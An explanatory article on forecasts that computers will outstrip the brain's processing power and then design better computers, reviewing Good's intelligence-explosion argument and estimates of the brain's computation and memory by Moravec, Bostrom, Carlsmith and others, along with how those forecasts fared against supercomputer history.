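# Forecasts that computers will surpass the brain's processing power and design better computers, and the physical limits on storing and moving information

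## What the argument says

Since the 1960s, statisticians, roboticists and philosophers have forecast that computers will overtake the human brain in processing power, the number of elementary operations performed each second. They forecast that machines will then match human ability in general and go on to design better computers than people can. If those computers design better ones still, ability could climb far above the human level in a short time. This climb is usually called an intelligence explosion or, more loosely and popularly, "the singularity". Because computers are physical objects, they are subject to limits on how much information a piece of matter can hold and how fast information can travel.

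In full, the argument has six premises:

1. The human brain does a finite amount of processing, and people can estimate how much.
2. The processing power of machines grows exponentially and will pass that amount at a date that people can forecast.
3. With enough processing power and suitable software, machines reach human ability.
4. Designing machines is one of the human abilities.
5. Machines therefore design better machines, which design better ones again, and so on.
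6. Physical limits lie too far off to prevent this.

Premises 1 to 3 concern when machines will match people, and premises 4 and 5 concern what happens next. Premise 6 is a reply to the objection that nothing physical grows exponentially forever. A person can accept some of these premises without the others. For example, they can think that a machine of human ability would improve on itself without having a view about when the hardware will be ready, which is roughly the position the argument started from.

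### Who put the premises forward

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the part about machines designing machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (The philosopher David Chalmers, quoting this passage in *The Singularity* (2010), stops just before the proviso.)

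Premise 4 follows from the definition, because a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity also surpasses everyone at designing machines. The six-premise version starts from a machine that merely matches people, so it needs a reason to think that matching leads to surpassing. Good offered only a guess. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable", without deriving the figure, that anyone who could build one could have ultraintelligence for double the cost.

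I. J. Good did not rely on a trend in hardware. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, perhaps a million times the brain's rate, but he noted that the cortex has several billion neurons all working in parallel. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be massively parallel too, though he allowed that a computer with reliable parts might need far fewer operations than the brain performs. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. No one did, so his timing was wrong, but his inference that such a machine could design better machines does not depend on the date.

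In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the processing power and memory a machine would need to match the brain's general intellectual performance, and extrapolated past trends to see when hardware would reach that level. He held that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get access to faster computers. In *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), he called the step from processing power to ability an assumption, and was clearer than most forecasters in this literature about what would refute it: a particular animal or human skill that robots still lack after their computers have enough power to match a whole brain. He saw no evidence of such a skill.

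Other writers combined the two halves of the argument. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge based his forecast of superhuman intelligence largely on the hardware trend. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he saw no reason why the new intelligences would not create still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale. He expected the software to arrive only after many false starts, when hardware was already well past the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). He wrote that computing grows exponentially (premise 2), that machines will reach human level once the software exists (premise 3), and that machines will eventually create their own next generation without human intervention (premise 5).

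All six premises appear in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1997 and extended with postscripts until 2008. He estimated the brain's processing power at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. To turn that into dates, he used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, which he restated as growth in computing power per dollar. The software would come from copying how the brain learns and what structure it starts with, once neuroscientists had worked out both. After that, "AIs would help constructing better AIs", and so forth. He took for granted that designing machines is a human ability. The paper set out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, which readers could easily take for a prediction. In the 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had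 chosen the word "case" deliberately and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

Bostrom treats physical limits more carefully than premise 6 suggests. Physics restricts how densely matter can store and process information, and he cites the Bekenstein bound, which caps the information that a region of given size and energy can contain. Colonising space would not sustain exponential growth either, because the volume within reach grows only as the cube of the elapsed time, so the growth must eventually end. But Bostrom also thought that Moore's law loses its credibility long before those absolute limits, and he trusted it for only about fifteen years ahead. The distance to the limits leaves room for the improvement that premise 6 needs. However, the possibility that the trend may end well before reaching them weakens premise 2, because computers could miss the forecast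 date even if meeting it were physically possible.

Kurzweil made a bolder claim, that the resources for continued exponential growth are "essentially without limit". By resources he meant the order that an evolutionary process builds up and the chaos of its surroundings, not how small a transistor can get. He expected Moore's law to end around 2019 and new designs, such as chips with thousands of layers of circuits, to take over. Chalmers made a much weaker claim. He accepted that physical law rules out unending growth, but thought human processing was unlikely to be anywhere near the limits of what is possible. His version is the one to test, because an intelligence explosion needs a lot of room above the human level but not infinite room.

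Chalmers also restated Good's inference in three steps. First there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, then AI more intelligent than any person, and then AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes there are no "defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of will to go on, or deliberate prevention. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. The argument requires that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems, which he assumed for simplicity.

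### Operations, doublings and bytes

Moravec measured processing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a very basic task, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result at a given place in memory. He put Apple's MacBook, which cost $1,099 in 2008, at about 10,000 MIPS, or ten billion instructions per second. He put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which is 10,000 times the laptop's figure.

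More recent writers mostly count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and measure speed in FLOP/s, the number of these per second. Instructions don't convert exactly to FLOP, because storing a number is an instruction but not a FLOP, and one instruction on a modern processor can perform several additions at once. This mismatch matters little when estimates of the brain's processing power differ from one another by a factor of a thousand.

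A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in a fixed time. Closing the MacBook's 10,000-fold gap would take about 13.3 doublings, because 2 to the power 13.3 is about 10,000. According to Moravec, the computer power available at a given price doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months during the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. At those rates, the gap would close in about 27, 20 and 13 years. He estimated 20 or 30 years, which fits only the two slower rates.

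The same arithmetic explains why forecasters have worried so little about the precision of their estimates of the brain's processing power. An error of a factor of 1,000 equals ten doublings, which moves the date by only ten to twenty years. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the length of every doubling in the forecast.

Price matters too. In 2008 a buyer with $11 million could have had Moravec's 100 million MIPS at once, as a heap of 10,000 MacBooks. For breaking a code the heap would have served well, since each laptop could search its own share of the keys. For a task in which every part depends on every other, the laptops would have spent much of their time waiting for one another's results. Processing power leaves that waiting out, and three further quantities describe it:

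- Memory capacity is the number of bits or bytes a device can hold. A bit is a single yes-or-no choice, and a byte is eight of them.
- Bandwidth is the number of bytes that can move each second between two places, such as memory and processor.
- Latency is the delay before the moved information arrives, however much or little of it there is.

*Apple vs. Oranges* (2025) found that the processor in Apple's M4 chip could exchange up to 103 gigabytes per second with memory, compared with 59 for the M1, which is three generations older. If an M4 laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory, its processor needs about a sixth of a second to read all of it once. A program that must go through the whole memory for every step can therefore take only about six steps a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Latency is the wait for an item from memory. In a wait of 100 nanoseconds, which is typical, the 2008 MacBook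 could have executed about 1,000 instructions, and greater bandwidth would not have shortened the wait.

Good had already distinguished storing information from retrieving it. He thought that a person learns at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine of the early 1960s could store that many without much difficulty. He found recall the nearly magical part of human memory. Bostrom considered memory capacity but took speed as the critical quantity, because computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second and the brain seemed to need no more than that. He did note in a 1998 postscript that the number of connections between chips had been a bottleneck for neural networks in hardware.

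Models are programs that learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training a model means adjusting its stored numbers repeatedly until its answers are good, and running it means using those numbers as they stand. Training takes a total number of operations, while running takes a certain number per second, so a computer that can run a model may be far too slow to train it. A training run of 10²¹ operations, small by current standards, would take the 2008 MacBook about 3,000 years, yet the same laptop might well run the finished model, slowly. Comparisons with the brain's operations per second are about running a model, so they don't show how much computation it takes to train a good one.

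Machines can pass on what they have learned by copying it, so one training run is enough for any number of them. Kurzweil observed that a person who learns French cannot download it to a friend.

### Power, ability and the next machine

Forecasters often infer that a computer with more processing power will have more ability, and that one with more ability will be able to improve the next machine. Processing power, ability and the power to improve the next machine are separate claims. If the MacBook were replaced with one twice as fast, the same programs would finish in half the time, but the new laptop could do nothing the old one couldn't do with more time. A better program would give the old MacBook a new ability without any increase in processing power.

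Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's experience. He called a mind that is merely faster than a human's weakly superhuman, and reserved "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in kind. Chalmers likewise treats speed and intelligence as independent, so that either could explode without the other. Speed would still be useful, because a machine with an engineer's ability and a thousand times the pace would get through many designs in a year. But someone has to give the machine that ability first. Kurzweil called processing power necessary but not sufficient, and both he and Chalmers regarded software as the harder part.

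A machine's general ability does not determine whether it can design a better computer. A system could write, translate and diagnose as well as any person yet design chips poorly, or it could design excellent chips and do nothing else. Good does not separate these abilities, because he defines his machine as excelling at everything. Design is also only part of making a computer. By Bostrom's figures, in the late 1990s a new chip took about 400 engineers, and a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion. Machines that replaced all 400 engineers would still have to wait for the factory, though improving only the software would not require one.

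Premise 2 can also depend on premise 5. Vinge described a future without any singularity, in which hardware performance levels off in the early 2000s because people cannot automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. They have very powerful computers but cannot improve them further. In that future, the exponential growth of premise 2 stops because machines never become good enough at the design work of premise 5.

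## How much the human brain computes and stores

The estimates that premise 1 relies on run from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. The range is wide mainly because some people estimate the processing power needed to simulate the brain's cells, while others estimate the power needed to perform the brain's tasks equally well. The argument for machines of human ability requires only enough processing power for the tasks.

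### Simulating the brain or matching its performance

Suppose an engineer finds an old, unmarked chip and wants a modern computer to do its job. She could trace every transistor and wire and write a program that simulates which transistors are on at each moment. The program would do whatever the chip did, even if she never learned what that was. If she then discovered that the chip came from a pocket calculator, she could replace the program with one that does the sums directly, in a few clock cycles.

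Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, used the example of a calculator chip to argue that simulating the brain's neurons would waste most of the operations. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that generally ran at 3 megahertz. To reproduce its behaviour exactly, a programmer needed a PC running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster. But PCs of the 1990s had run the same games at 25 megahertz, with some patches and small errors in the picture. In 2011, the fastest computer available still could not simulate every transistor of the 1972 arcade game Pong in real time.

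The engineer's shortcut requires knowing what the chip is for, and neuroscientists rarely know that about a part of the brain. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscientific methods on a simulated 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. They found structure in the data but could not work out from it how the chip processes information. Neuroscientists have much worse access to real brains, since they can record from only a limited number of neurons at once.

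The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith cites that experiment as one reason to treat every estimate with caution. He consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and his review, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), is the fullest on the subject. It includes Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing power needed to simulate the brain at different levels of detail. A model of the average activity of groups of neurons would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a model of individual neurons firing 10¹⁸, and a model of the random behaviour of single molecules 10⁴³. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain simulation, the consensus was between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. These figures were very rough, and people who attend such a workshop may not be typical of neuroscientists.

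Matching the brain's performance is easier in one way, because the computer can use any method that works, but it has to work across all the tasks. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model that someone has trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. (They call such a model a simulation and reserve "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal workings, so their "simulation" is nearly the opposite of what most forecasters mean by the word.)

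### Scaling up from the retina

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a chapter of his 1998 book, Moravec estimated the processing power needed for the brain's tasks. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because existing robot vision programs did something similar. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections, ten times a second, take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by that ratio to get 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

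A rate of 100 trillion instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec said this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that each do the job of a thousand neurons, as an engineer's computer does the job of a calculator chip.

The factor of 100,000 is the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and Moravec gave no reason for scaling by size rather than by number of neurons. By his count the retina has 100 million neurons, so the brain has only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neurons would have given him an estimate of 10¹² instructions per second.

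The starting figure is also doubtful, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It can anticipate motion, signal the absence of something expected and adapt to different lighting. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith considered neural networks that predict more accurately how the retina's output cells fire. Running them for a whole retina would take about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and scaling up to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith put little weight on this estimate, partly because the networks may use many more operations than the retina's task requires. Still, estimates scaled up from the retina can range from 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on what people think the retina does and how they scale it.

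Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's processing power. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, but he had no separate evidence for this. If the efficiency were a hundred times lower, the same match would have supported an estimate a hundred times higher, or 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

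### Counting signals between neurons

The more common way to estimate the brain's processing power is to count signals. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels along its fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it affects other neurons. Forecasters multiply the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive at each one and by the number of operations they think each arrival is equivalent to.

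Bostrom assumed that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and that each synapse carries 100 signals per second at 5 bits per signal. Multiplying these figures gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second. He treated each bit as one operation and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations per second. In 1999, Kurzweil assumed 10¹⁴ connections making 200 calculations per second each, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

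Bostrom thought that the brain's processing power could not be much higher than his estimate but might be much lower. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to be distinguishable from noise, so many of the signals he had counted could be duplicates. He attributed the thousandfold gap between his estimate and Moravec's to this redundancy.

A simpler explanation is that neurons fire much less often than Bostrom supposed. Spikes use energy, and Peter Lennie (2003) calculated that if every neuron averaged only 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated an average of 0.16 per second for the cortex, and Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 per second. At 0.1 signals per second, Bostrom's product falls to 2.5 × 10¹⁴, which is close to Moravec's figure even without allowing for redundancy.

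Carlsmith's own count, which he calls the mechanistic method, starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. A computer can represent each spike's arrival with a single addition (1 FLOP), because the main effect of a spike is to raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. Some neuroscientists think that how this effect rises and fades also matters, and one of them, Rahul Sarpeshkar, allows 40 FLOP for it. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP to leave some margin. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, his range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

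| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Operations per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |

Bostrom's total is close to the top of Carlsmith's range only by coincidence. Bostrom assumes that signals arrive a hundred times as often, while Carlsmith's upper estimate assumes twice as many synapses and twenty times as much computation per signal. Within Carlsmith's range, the computation per signal varies by a factor of 100, and the synapse count and firing rate vary by a factor of 10 each.

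A program must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith's range allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this. The simplest widely used models, which add up incoming signals until they reach a threshold, need 5,000 to 13,000. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks different ions flowing through the cell's membrane, needs about a million, but Carlsmith expected many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary. He was less sure about learning, though several models of it plausibly fit within the same range. The brain also signals in slower, less precise ways, such as through chemicals that spread between cells. He guessed that these add little to the total, even if they matter to how the brain works.

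Many people who build brain simulations get higher estimates because they update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. At a thousand steps per second, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, before counting the operations in each update.

### Carlsmith's other methods and his judgement

Carlsmith also scaled up from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. A person can recognise about ten images per second, and the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that rate. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith supposed that recognising images uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's, and that a network as good as a person would need 100 times the FLOP/s. This gives 10¹⁵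 to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He described those two assumptions as "very made-up", so this estimate only weakly supports his other range, though the two agree.

A third method starts from the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a computer that erased bits as ordinary chips do could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on 20 watts. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that matching the brain requires far less, although this figure is not a strict upper bound because the brain need not work like an ordinary chip.

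The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers pass information internally. The research group AI Impacts estimated how many signals cross the brain's synapses each second. Supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP for every connection they can follow in a standard test, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with a single graphics chip, the V100. He thought the chip communicated at least as well as the brain, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less for the brain. The estimates probably differ because a supercomputer, unlike a single chip, has to send much of its data between chips. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

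Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He pointed out that it is generally easier to show that an amount is sufficient than that it is necessary, and compared his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks would certainly be enough to bridge the river, but a better design might use far fewer. He found the reasons to think his range is too high more persuasive than the reasons to think it is too low.

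Byrnes argued for the low end. He accepted 10¹⁴ synapses and one FLOP per signal, and thought that programmers who understood the brain's methods could reduce the computation by perhaps another factor of 100 by running those methods directly, though he did not justify that number. He called 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound and gave a 75% chance that a high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AI of human level at human speed. At that time the median of 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 3,000 times his bound. Their question had a lower bar for ability, but the software would be only five years old.

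### How much the brain stores

People who estimate storage from anatomy also count synapses, because the best evidence suggests that most memory is stored in the strengths of synapses. Moravec assumed that each synapse has enough distinguishable states to store about one byte, which gives 100 terabytes for 10¹⁴ synapses. This fits the usual ratio of memory to speed in computers, and he took the match as support for his estimates of both storage and speed. But the match is weak evidence, because he had simply picked the figure of one byte.

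Thomas Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured synapses in rat brain tissue and concluded from their sizes that each stores at least 4.7 bits, which corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses would hold 59 terabytes, fairly close to Moravec's guess. Carlsmith cites other studies with estimates from 0.25 to 5 bits per synapse. At 0.25 bits, the total would be about 3 terabytes.

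The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the Landauer of the physical limit on erasing bits) started from behaviour instead. In 1986 he estimated how fast people add lasting information to memory and lose it, then added up the net gain over a lifetime to get about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Bartol's figure for the synapses is nearly 500,000 times as large.

Byrnes made a similar estimate with newer evidence. He supposed that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of information a language model stores, such as grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge, and that this part would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. For the whole cortex he got 10 gigabytes. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text alone might compress to 3 gigabytes, and he revised his estimate for the cortex to at most 100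 gigabytes.

Estimates of the brain's storage based on behaviour and on anatomy differ so much partly because they measure different things. The number of states a synapse can be in is a capacity, which the brain need not fill with useful information. Memory tests measure only the knowledge they cover, so they miss some of what a person has stored. People who work from behaviour also count information in its most compact form, though there are reasons for the brain not to store it that way.

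Synapses process signals as well as store information. Byrnes suggests that if a single fact has to affect a thousand different calculations, the brain may need a thousand synapses to hold it. The visual cortex probably contains hundreds of thousands of small patches that each have to learn to detect edges, whereas a programmer can write one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Byrnes also thinks much of the brain's capacity may go to tracking possibilities it has not yet ruled out. Similarly, a large neural network may need its size while learning, even though programmers can later compress it.

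Simulating the brain's cells therefore requires the tens or hundreds of terabytes estimated from its synapses, but matching only its performance may take much less, though how much less is uncertain. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay, objected that compressing memory requires extra operations, so a machine with a small memory might need far more processing power. Byrnes doubted this because he estimated that the language model GPT-3 used about a tenth of the operations that the comparable part of the cortex would use for one thought.

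### A single neuron may compute far more

Every estimate that counts only a few operations per signal treats the neuron as a fairly simple device. To test how complicated one neuron is, David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a neuron from the cortex. They needed a network with seven layers to predict the model's spikes and voltage to the millisecond, and Carlsmith calculated that running this network would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain with 10¹¹ neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times the amount that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. When the researchers removed one kind of receptor from the neuron model, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer could predict its output.

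Replying to an earlier version of the paper, from 2020, Carlsmith noted that the researchers regarded their network as an upper bound and thought that someone could find a smaller one. They had also demanded very precise predictions, and nobody knows whether the brain's performance depends on such precision. Most importantly, a system can be hard to predict even if it can't do the computation needed to predict it. Meteorologists may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but they can't use the hurricane to run the supercomputer's calculations. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing the neuron's abilities directly by teaching a living one to recognise handwritten digits. Success would make the high estimates much more credible, but Christiano was very sceptical that the test would succeed.

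Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that anatomy limits how much computation dendrites can add. Most signals reach a neuron on its dendrites, which branch like a tree, and the complications arise where the branches combine them. A simple model of a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and one more complex step, which Carlsmith counts as 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own complex step, raises the total only to 1,120. Because a tree cannot have more junctions than inputs, the total can rise by a factor of about eleven at most. But Carlsmith counts operations only for the spikes that arrive, and if a program had to recalculate hundreds of branches every millisecond, the total could still rise a hundredfold or more. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty about how much computation it takes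 to work out when neurons fire.

### FLOP/s may be the wrong unit

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but points out that neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers. Their behaviour depends on the timing of signals and the surrounding chemistry, and it is partly random. Carlsmith answers this objection by saying that he never assumed the brain performs FLOP. He asked how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same tasks, which is like asking how many bricks it would take to replace a steel bridge. The question makes sense even though the steel bridge contains no bricks, but the answer depends on the design of the brick bridge.

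A more serious complaint is that FLOP/s doesn't measure memory or bandwidth. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain on the human scale, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapse strengths, so he regenerated the brain's anatomy at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does. Carlsmith doesn't dispute this. He assumes the computer has enough of everything else, and warns readers not to infer from his figures that a particular machine could match a person.

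How quickly a computer can read through all the knowledge in a human-level program depends on how much storage that knowledge takes. The graphics card in Byrnes's gaming PC performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and reads 10¹² bytes per second from its memory. If the program needs 10 gigabytes of knowledge, the card can read all of it 100 times per second. If it needs a byte for each synapse, as Moravec supposed, one pass takes 100 seconds, and no card of that kind could hold the data. Byrnes assumed 16 gigabytes of memory, so even his later figure of 100 gigabytes would not fit.

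### People act at about ten bits per second

A very different objection suggests that all these estimates are far too high. In *The unbearable slowness of being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. The senses take in about a billion. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* derives that figure from the cones, the cells that detect colour. One eye has 6 million of them, and each produces about 270 bits per second.

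The 10 bits per second count only choices that change the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) uses typing as an example. Pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. A very fast typist produces about ten characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit.

Matching a person could take 10¹⁵ operations per second even though people make so few choices, because an answer that conveys few bits can take a lot of computation to produce. A chess position usually offers around 35 legal moves, so choosing one conveys about 5 bits. At Moravec's figure of 3 million MIPS, Deep Blue would have performed about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations in three minutes spent on a single move. Zheng and Meister regard it as unexplained that the brain uses billions of neurons to process 10 bits per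 second, but they do not claim that a slow computer could replace a brain.

Their figure is more useful for estimating storage, because they find that people memorise things at roughly the same rate. Someone who memorised 10 bits every second for 80 years would accumulate about 3 gigabytes. That is more than Landauer's estimate and less than Byrnes's, and thousands of times less than the synapses could hold if Bartol is right.

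### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers give new estimates but have not narrowed Carlsmith's range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, assumes that the hardest tasks need 30 times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. It gives this figure an uncertainty of a factor of 100 either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, from a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and states that the question has "no canonical answer". It puts memory at 10¹⁵ bytes. The paper misreports Bartol's result as 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse instead of 4.7 bits, but the correct figure, multiplied by 10¹⁵ synapses, gives 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which is close to its total.

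The highest recent estimate is in a preprint, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which puts the brain's processing power at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and its memory at 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes, 75,000 times Moravec's figure. The processing estimate assumes that each spike takes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP and that every neuron fires at its maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. With Carlsmith's average firing rates, the same calculation gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is within his range.

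Better evidence could come from small animals. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the worm reproduced specific behaviours, and a single graphics chip could simulate an insect's whole nervous system. Researchers have been held back less by processing power than by a lack of data on how the mapped neurons behave and by not knowing which biological details a faithful model has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues want to identify those details in worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies before anyone attempts to model a mammal. If a model with simple neurons behaved like a real fly, the estimates above 10¹⁷ would lose much of their support,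 although a program that did the fly's tasks in its own way might still need far less processing power than the model.

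## The forecast dates and what happened

The forecasts for supercomputers came true roughly on time. The forecasts for a $1,000 computer have been less accurate, and the best known of them missed by a factor of 30 to 30,000, depending on how precise the arithmetic has to be. People can make a supercomputer faster by spending more on it, but a $1,000 computer gets faster only if hardware gets cheaper.

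| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Assumed doubling time | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | about 2 years | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | about 2 years | $1,000 computer | by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 12 months | largest supercomputers | about 2008 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 12 months | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
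| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 12 to 18 months | fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ | 12 to 18 months | fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 |
| Kurzweil in Scientific American, 2008 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 12 months | $1,000 computer | about 2020 |
| Kurzweil in Scientific American, 2008 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for every person alive | 12 months | $1,000 computer | 2055 |

The two earliest forecasts come from Moravec's book *Mind Children*. He cared about the $1,000 machine because he thought humanlike computers would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. In 1998 he argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of real humans were available. Bostrom instead asked when the best experimental machine would be fast enough, and allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to get the same capacity.

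### Supercomputers

Twice a year since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked supercomputers by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*, IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 1.37 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in June 2005, after its builders doubled its size. They doubled it again that year, and it reached 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Bostrom recorded the crossing in a postscript of October 2005, near the early end of his range and about three years before Moravec's date. Moravec's 1988 forecast for a $10 million machine also came true, since by 2008 even $10 million of ordinary laptops could together execute about 9 × 10¹³ instructions per second.

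In August 2000, Bostrom thought hardware was running ahead of schedule because IBM was planning a Blue Gene computer for about 2005 that would exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second. This was too optimistic, as the Blue Gene that IBM had by then was less than a third as fast.

The first machine to measure above 10¹⁷ was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 1.22 × 10¹⁷ in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018). China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak slightly above 10¹⁷ in 2016 but measured 0.93 × 10¹⁷ on the test. Both dates fall within Bostrom's range of 2015 to 2024. He started from a machine of 1.5 × 10¹² in December 1997, so reaching Summit took 16.3 doublings in 20.5 years, or one every 15 months, which is halfway between the two doubling times he considered.

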